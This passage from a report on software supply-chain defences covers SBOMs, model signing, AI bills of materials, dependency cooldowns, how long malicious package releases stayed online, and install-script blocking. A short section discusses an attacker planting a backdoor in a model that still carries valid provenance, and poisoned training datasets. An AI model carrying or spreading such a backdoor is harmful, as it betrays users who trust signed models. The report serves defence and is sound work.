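From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to draw up an SBOM covering at least a product's top-level dependencies. Manufacturers will not have to publish it or give it to customers, and they could leave out LiteLLM if it was included only as a dependency of another package. A law firm that wants earlier warning should therefore ask in its contract for a complete list with every release. For software that runs on the vendor's servers and changes several times a day, a searchable list that the vendor keeps up to date would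 be more useful than a file sent with each release.

### Signed models and AI bills of materials

A model often consists of many files. Model signing creates a hash of each file and signs the list of hashes, so a customer can detect a missing or altered file. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for this in April 2025. A signature protects against someone replacing the weights on a download site, but it can't reveal a backdoor that was in the model when the publisher signed it.

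Provenance is weaker for models than for ordinary software, because nobody can check a model by retraining it and comparing hashes. Cesarano and Monperrus consider an attacker who takes over a legitimate training cluster and produces a model with a backdoor. The model would still have valid provenance. They argue that SLSA and similar systems only move the customer's trust from the model to whoever vouches for its training.

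One practical proposal is to separate training from the steps of producing a model that others can check. Preparing the data and converting the finished model to another format can give the same result every time, so others can repeat those steps and compare hashes. Customers would then have to rely on the producer's own account only for the training step, perhaps supported by hardware that records what ran on it. Such hardware exists, but not at the scale needed to train the largest models.

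An AI bill of materials extends the inventory to models and data. It can record a model's version, the model it was adapted from, its training datasets and the software used. SPDX and CycloneDX now have fields for this. If the makers of image models had filled them in, people could have searched for models trained on LAION-5B when researchers found abuse images in that dataset.

An inventory's fields are hard to fill in correctly. A developer can merge several models into one, or train a small model to imitate a large one, so a model may have many ancestors at different organizations. Cesarano and Monperrus find that current software records these relationships only partially. The inventory also has to identify the exact file, because a compressed copy of a model often keeps the original's name but gives different answers. An adapter, a small set of extra weights, works only with the exact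 model it was trained for, and a search index works only with the model that created it. Ordinary package lists don't record these requirements, and no installer enforces them.

It is hard to tell how widely vendors used AI bills of materials in 2026, because vendors can give them to customers privately and the existence of a format doesn't mean that anyone uses it. Signing is easier to observe because publishers post the signatures, but outsiders can't see how many customers check them before loading a model.

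A complete record of a downloaded model could give customers an early warning. If researchers announced that a certain dataset was poisoned, the law firm could check the record for it and ask the vendor about it the same day. If the model is rented, the vendor can list little more than the provider's name for it. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a test in which GPT-4 got 84% of questions about prime numbers right, but only 51% three months later. The provider had published no record of what changed, and an inventory would have listed "GPT-4" on both dates.

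## The case for waiting before installing new releases

A company can avoid many malicious releases, without examining any of them, by waiting a few days before installing new software. A cooldown is a rule against installing a release until it has been public for a set time. Its supporters argue that someone finds most malicious releases within hours, that someone would still find them that quickly if ordinary users waited, and that few updates are urgent. If all three claims are true, a short wait removes most of the risk with little drawback.

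### How package managers apply a cooldown

With a cooldown, an installer skips every version released more recently than a set limit and installs the newest of the rest. If the maker of the contract assistant had set a one-day limit, an installer fetching LiteLLM on March 24 would have skipped the two malicious versions and installed an older one.

Renovate, a tool that proposes dependency updates, has offered a waiting period for new releases since 2019, according to *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026). The wait was originally meant to avoid releases that their makers soon withdrew. Dependabot, GitHub's own update tool, added a similar wait, called a cooldown, in July 2025. Tanaka and colleagues found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects using Dependabot had adopted the cooldown by the end of April 2026,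 most often with a wait of seven days.

Few developers turn on a cooldown themselves, so the defaults matter a great deal. pnpm, a package manager for JavaScript, made a one-day wait its default on April 28, 2026, according to blog.stephane-robert.info. Dependabot adopted a three-day default on July 14, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). npm has had the setting since February but leaves it off by default. In October, Composer, the package manager for PHP, added an optional cooldown, and Gooding (2026), in *Rust 1.100 Will Add Dependency Cooldowns to Cargo*, reported that Rust's package manager would do the same.

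The waiting period is easy to set incorrectly. npm counts it in days and pnpm counts it in minutes (mcollina, *Configuring minimum release age across npm, pnpm, and yarn*), so a developer who copies the number 7 from npm to pnpm gets a wait of seven minutes. If no suitable version is old enough, pnpm by default installs a newer one anyway (Santos-Grueiro, 2026, *A Difference Without a Distinction*). Current versions of pnpm strictly enforce the limit if the developer sets it explicitly.

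In May 2026 the Nx project had configured a seven-day cooldown on new releases, but its old version of pnpm did not support the setting and ignored it. A contributor installed a malicious package 77 minutes after its release, and the credentials it stole contributed to the malicious Nx Console extension a week later, according to Nesbitt's *Unfinished Work in Package Security* (2026). Nesbitt's *Package Manager Trends* (2026) notes that pnpm 12 now stops with an error when it finds a setting it does not recognize, but older versions of pip still ignore the cooldown silently. AWS's *Secure your npm and pip package updates in Amazon Linux* gives this as a reason the setting is safe to deploy immediately. Ignoring the setting breaks nothing, but a company could believe it had a cooldown when it had none.

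A setting also has to reach every machine, and OpenAI's had not reached the two computers that the TanStack malware infected. A company can avoid both problems by enforcing the wait on a proxy, a server through which all its computers download their packages. *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (Jurković, 2026) describes such a proxy.

Finally, the installer needs a release date that an attacker can't change. Composer's cooldown did not ship in an earlier version of the program because publishers controlled the date in a package's metadata, according to *Composer 2.11 Cooldown Policy* (Shocm, 2026). An attacker could have backdated a malicious release to avoid the wait.

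### How long malicious releases last

| Malicious release in 2026 | Time available | Do the cooldowns in npm and pip cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cline, February | About 8 hours | Yes |
| LiteLLM, March | 2 h 32 min | Yes |
| Telnyx, March | 3 h 42 min | Yes |
| Axios, March | 2 h 54 min | Yes |
| Bitwarden's command-line tool, April | 93 min | Yes |
| TanStack, May | About 30 min | Yes |
| node-ipc, May | Under 24 hours | Yes |
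| Nx Console, May | About 18 min | No, it is an editor extension |
| LiteLLM, October | 1 h 44 min on PyPI, 2 h 34 min as a container image | Only on PyPI |
| Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace, October | About 11 hours | No, it is an editor extension |

The figures for Bitwarden, TanStack and node-ipc come from AWS. Waiting one day before installing would have avoided all ten releases, and waiting seven days would have given no further protection against them. But these are well-known attacks, mostly on popular software that many people inspect. The table also can't include malware that nobody has found yet.

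Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 attacks from 2018 to 2026 in which someone used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages. They involved 41 malicious releases of 15 packages, 12 of them on npm and three on PyPI. Half of the releases were online for 3.1 hours or less. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of the 41, and a seven-day wait 40. The remaining release has no known removal time. The longest known exposure was two and a half days, so a three-day wait would have kept out as many releases as a seven-day wait.

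This sample also came from public write-ups, so Santos-Grueiro checked a much broader sample of 4,229 malicious versions of established npm packages from April 2023 to September 2026. The study measured the time until a public advisory for each version.

| Wait | Reconstructed releases kept out (of 41) | Malicious npm versions with an advisory by then (of 4,229) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 36 (88%) | 76% |
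| 7 days | 40 (98%) | 83% |
| 30 days | 40 (98%) | 90% |

The last column probably understates the protection, because advisories often appear after a registry has removed the malware. Even so, the first premise holds only for most malicious releases. Perhaps one in eight to one in four remain available for more than a day, and waiting a week instead of a day stops only some of those. Malicious packages used to last much longer. In the attacks from 2015 to 2019 that *Backstabber's Knife Collection* examined, the median malicious package lasted 67 days, so a week's wait would have failed against more than half of them.

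Experts disagree about how long to wait. AWS recommends one day and GitHub chose three. Semgrep, a security company, recommends a week in *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages?* (2026), and Tassio (2026), a doctoral student at the University of Kansas who analyzed npm advisories, recommends eight days. *The case for a cooldown* supports GitHub's choice with a review of 21 widely reported incidents. This is apparently the survey in daniakash.pages.dev's *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense*, which covers the attacks that developers were most likely to have heard of and states that it is not a controlled study. Santos-Grueiro's figures are better evidence for three days, provided that a company can make exceptions for urgent fixes.

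### Who would find the malware if everyone waited

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that people who wait rely on others to get hacked first. Those who install immediately serve as unpaid testers, and if everyone waited a week, the malware might be discovered a week later.

The March attack on LiteLLM supports this objection. Callum McMahon found the malware because it crashed his computer, and PyPI received its first report ten minutes after he posted his. If he had used a cooldown, he would not have installed it that day. Developers who used Axios were also the first to raise the alarm about the attack on it. But a researcher at a security company reported the October attack on LiteLLM within 27 minutes, security researchers discovered the attack on TanStack, and either Cursor or the security company Phorion found the altered Claude Code extension. Users made two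 of these five discoveries and specialists made three, which is too few to calculate a rate but enough to show that malware can be found without a victim.

Scanners can examine a release without waiting for anyone to use it. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) describes a research tool that took an average of 34 seconds per package. Over three months it found 219 malicious packages on PyPI, and PyPI's staff confirmed and removed every one. People or automated systems had downloaded them 39,420 times by then, so automated scanning does not always catch malware before it is downloaded.

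npm went further in July 2026. According to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026), it now scans a new release before anyone can install it, which usually takes about five minutes. OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* welcomes the change but points out that npm was already scanning every version, and that several large attacks got through. It expects the new check to catch known patterns and miss malware that activates later or only in certain places, because five minutes leaves little time to run a program and watch what it does. GitHub has published no detection rate that would settle the matter.

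A cooldown gives slower checks time to finish. Researchers can run a suspicious package on an isolated machine with no real keys on it while everyone else waits. Somebody has to inspect or run the release, but it doesn't have to be a law firm's vendor, so the second premise is mostly right. If everyone waited, some discoveries would probably still be delayed, especially of malware exposed by an accident, as LiteLLM's was.

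Universal waiting is a long way off. AWS cites Datadog research that found 54% of JavaScript applications had installed a package less than a day after its release. The moral objection is stronger, since these early installers do bear a risk that benefits others. But a company that waits doesn't make the release more dangerous for them, and it leaves the attacker with fewer credentials to steal and use against the next project.

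### When a fix can't wait

Most updates add features or fix minor bugs, and delaying them does little harm. In its first twelve days, Jurković's proxy blocked 71 downloads because the releases were too new. Those he checked were ordinary, harmless releases of common development tools, and the proxy delayed them by only days.

The delay can also break automated builds. Classmethod's *pnpm v11 minimumReleaseAge Causes Dependabot CI Failures* (2026) describes a project in which Dependabot proposed an update that included a transitive dependency less than five hours old. pnpm blocked the installation, and the build failed. Developers can avoid this by setting the same waiting period in both tools.

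Security fixes are the serious exception. Attackers began exploiting CVE-2026-42208, a flaw in the LiteLLM gateway, about 36 hours after its advisory was widely indexed. If a company waits *w* days to install a fix that comes out *h* days before the advisory, and attacks begin *a* days after the advisory, the company is open to attack for *w* − *h* − *a* days, or not at all if the result is negative. If LiteLLM's fix and advisory had appeared together, a seven-day wait with no exception for security fixes would have left the gateway open to attack for about 7 − 0 − 1.5 = 5.5 days. A three-day wait would have left it open for about 1.5 days, and a one-day wait would have ended before the attacks began.

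Developers often release a fix before the flaw is publicly announced. *Open or Sneaky?* (2021) examined 3,655 security advisories and found that 69% came out after the fix, with a median delay of 25 days. In most of those cases, a customer who waited seven days before installing new releases could still have installed the fix before the flaw became public. This is less reassuring now than in 2021, because attackers can use AI to work out a flaw from the corrected code without waiting for an advisory.

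Many projects also take far longer than a week to install fixes, even without a cooldown. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) examined projects that use Maven, a build tool for Java. In its largest group, 445 cases in which a project responded after a flaw became public, the median time until someone proposed the update was 105 days. Only 90 of the proposals came within a week. For such projects, a cooldown adds little to the delay. But it could seriously delay urgent fixes at a company that normally installs them the same day, so the third premise holds only if the cooldown has exceptions.

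### Exemptions and how attackers could abuse them

Dependabot applies its default wait only to routine updates and still proposes security updates immediately. Renovate and Hex, a package manager for the Elixir and Erlang languages, can also lift the wait when an advisory appears. *This Week in Package Management* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that Composer lets a developer skip the wait for one command. npm warns the developer when the wait is holding back a security fix.

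An attacker who has stolen a publishing token could describe a malicious release as an urgent security fix. Any automatic exemption from the waiting period should therefore rely on an advisory from someone other than the package's publisher, and it should allow only the version named in that advisory. AWS offers two sample scripts that find packages with known flaws and update them without the wait. The Python script installs the corrected version listed in the advisory, but the npm script installs the newest version. If an attacker published malware after the genuine fix, the npm script would install the malware. AWS warns that the scripts are demonstrations and that developers should review packages before updating them automatically.

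Several package managers also let developers exempt packages they trust from the wait, which is risky because attackers prefer to hijack those packages. Santos-Grueiro gives an example from a related pnpm setting, which rejects a release if it has weaker evidence of its origin than earlier releases did. A developer who exempted all of Axios to install the maintainers' version 0.30.3 would also have let in the attackers' 0.30.4. Exempting only 0.30.3 would have avoided this. Santos-Grueiro found 290 public projects that had exempted whole packages.

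For a flaw like CVE-2026-42208, the maker of the contract assistant should exempt only the corrected version of LiteLLM from the wait. Everything else should still wait, including any new dependencies the corrected version adds. Someone should also review the changes before installing it. This takes some effort, but urgent fixes are rare enough that a small team can manage it.

### Attacks that a cooldown misses

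A cooldown fails if the malware goes undetected for longer than the wait. The malicious SolarWinds updates went out for months before anyone noticed, and an attacker who expects a seven-day wait can write malware that does nothing for eight days. GitHub acknowledges that waiting does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by a maintainer or a compromised build system. Waiting can still help against a compromised build system if someone notices the problem quickly. LiteLLM's build system produced the malicious release in October, and a one-day wait would have kept it out.

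Waiting also helps only when the malicious code arrives in a new release. In the Trivy attack, the attackers moved existing version tags to malicious code. *Dependency cooldowns* treats this as a different kind of problem. A rule that checked only the version's age would have let the code through, so developers need to pin components whose tags can be moved by hash. With npm and pip, a cooldown also has no effect on versions that a project has already pinned, because it applies only when the installer chooses a version. If a malicious version gets into the list of pinned versions, every later installation will fetch it. Recent versions of pnpm, however, check the list again before installing.

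Delaying updates does not protect against attacks that involve no new package, such as signing a forged program with a stolen key or stealing secrets stored with a company like Vercel.

### What blocking install scripts adds

Many packages contain a script that runs automatically during installation, for instance to compile code for the user's computer, and the Axios attackers used one to start their malware. Since version 12, released in July 2026, npm no longer runs these scripts for dependencies unless the developer has approved them. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) adds that, by default, npm does not fetch dependencies from Git repositories or other web addresses. pnpm began blocking dependencies' install scripts in January 2025.

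Blocking scripts protects people even when nobody has discovered the malware, which a cooldown cannot do. It would have kept the Axios backdoor off a developer's machine even in the first minute after the release. The protection could be broad, because *Cutting the Gordian Knot* found that 94.4% of the malicious PyPI packages it studied acted during installation. However, those are Python packages, which npm's new default does not cover, and pip can still run a package's own code while building it.

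Attackers can also put malware in a package's ordinary code, where it runs as soon as a program uses the package. One of the malicious LiteLLM versions in March worked this way. In September 2025 attackers altered chalk, debug and other popular npm packages so that they replaced cryptocurrency wallet addresses in web applications. That code ran in the browser and needed no install script, but the altered versions were online for only about two hours, so customers who waited a day before installing new releases would have avoided them.

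Waiting before installing new releases and blocking install scripts are worth doing together. The main drawback of blocking scripts is that developers have to approve the packages that need them. An attacker who hijacks an approved package can then run a script again, but if approval covers only the package's current version, developers have to approve the new release first.
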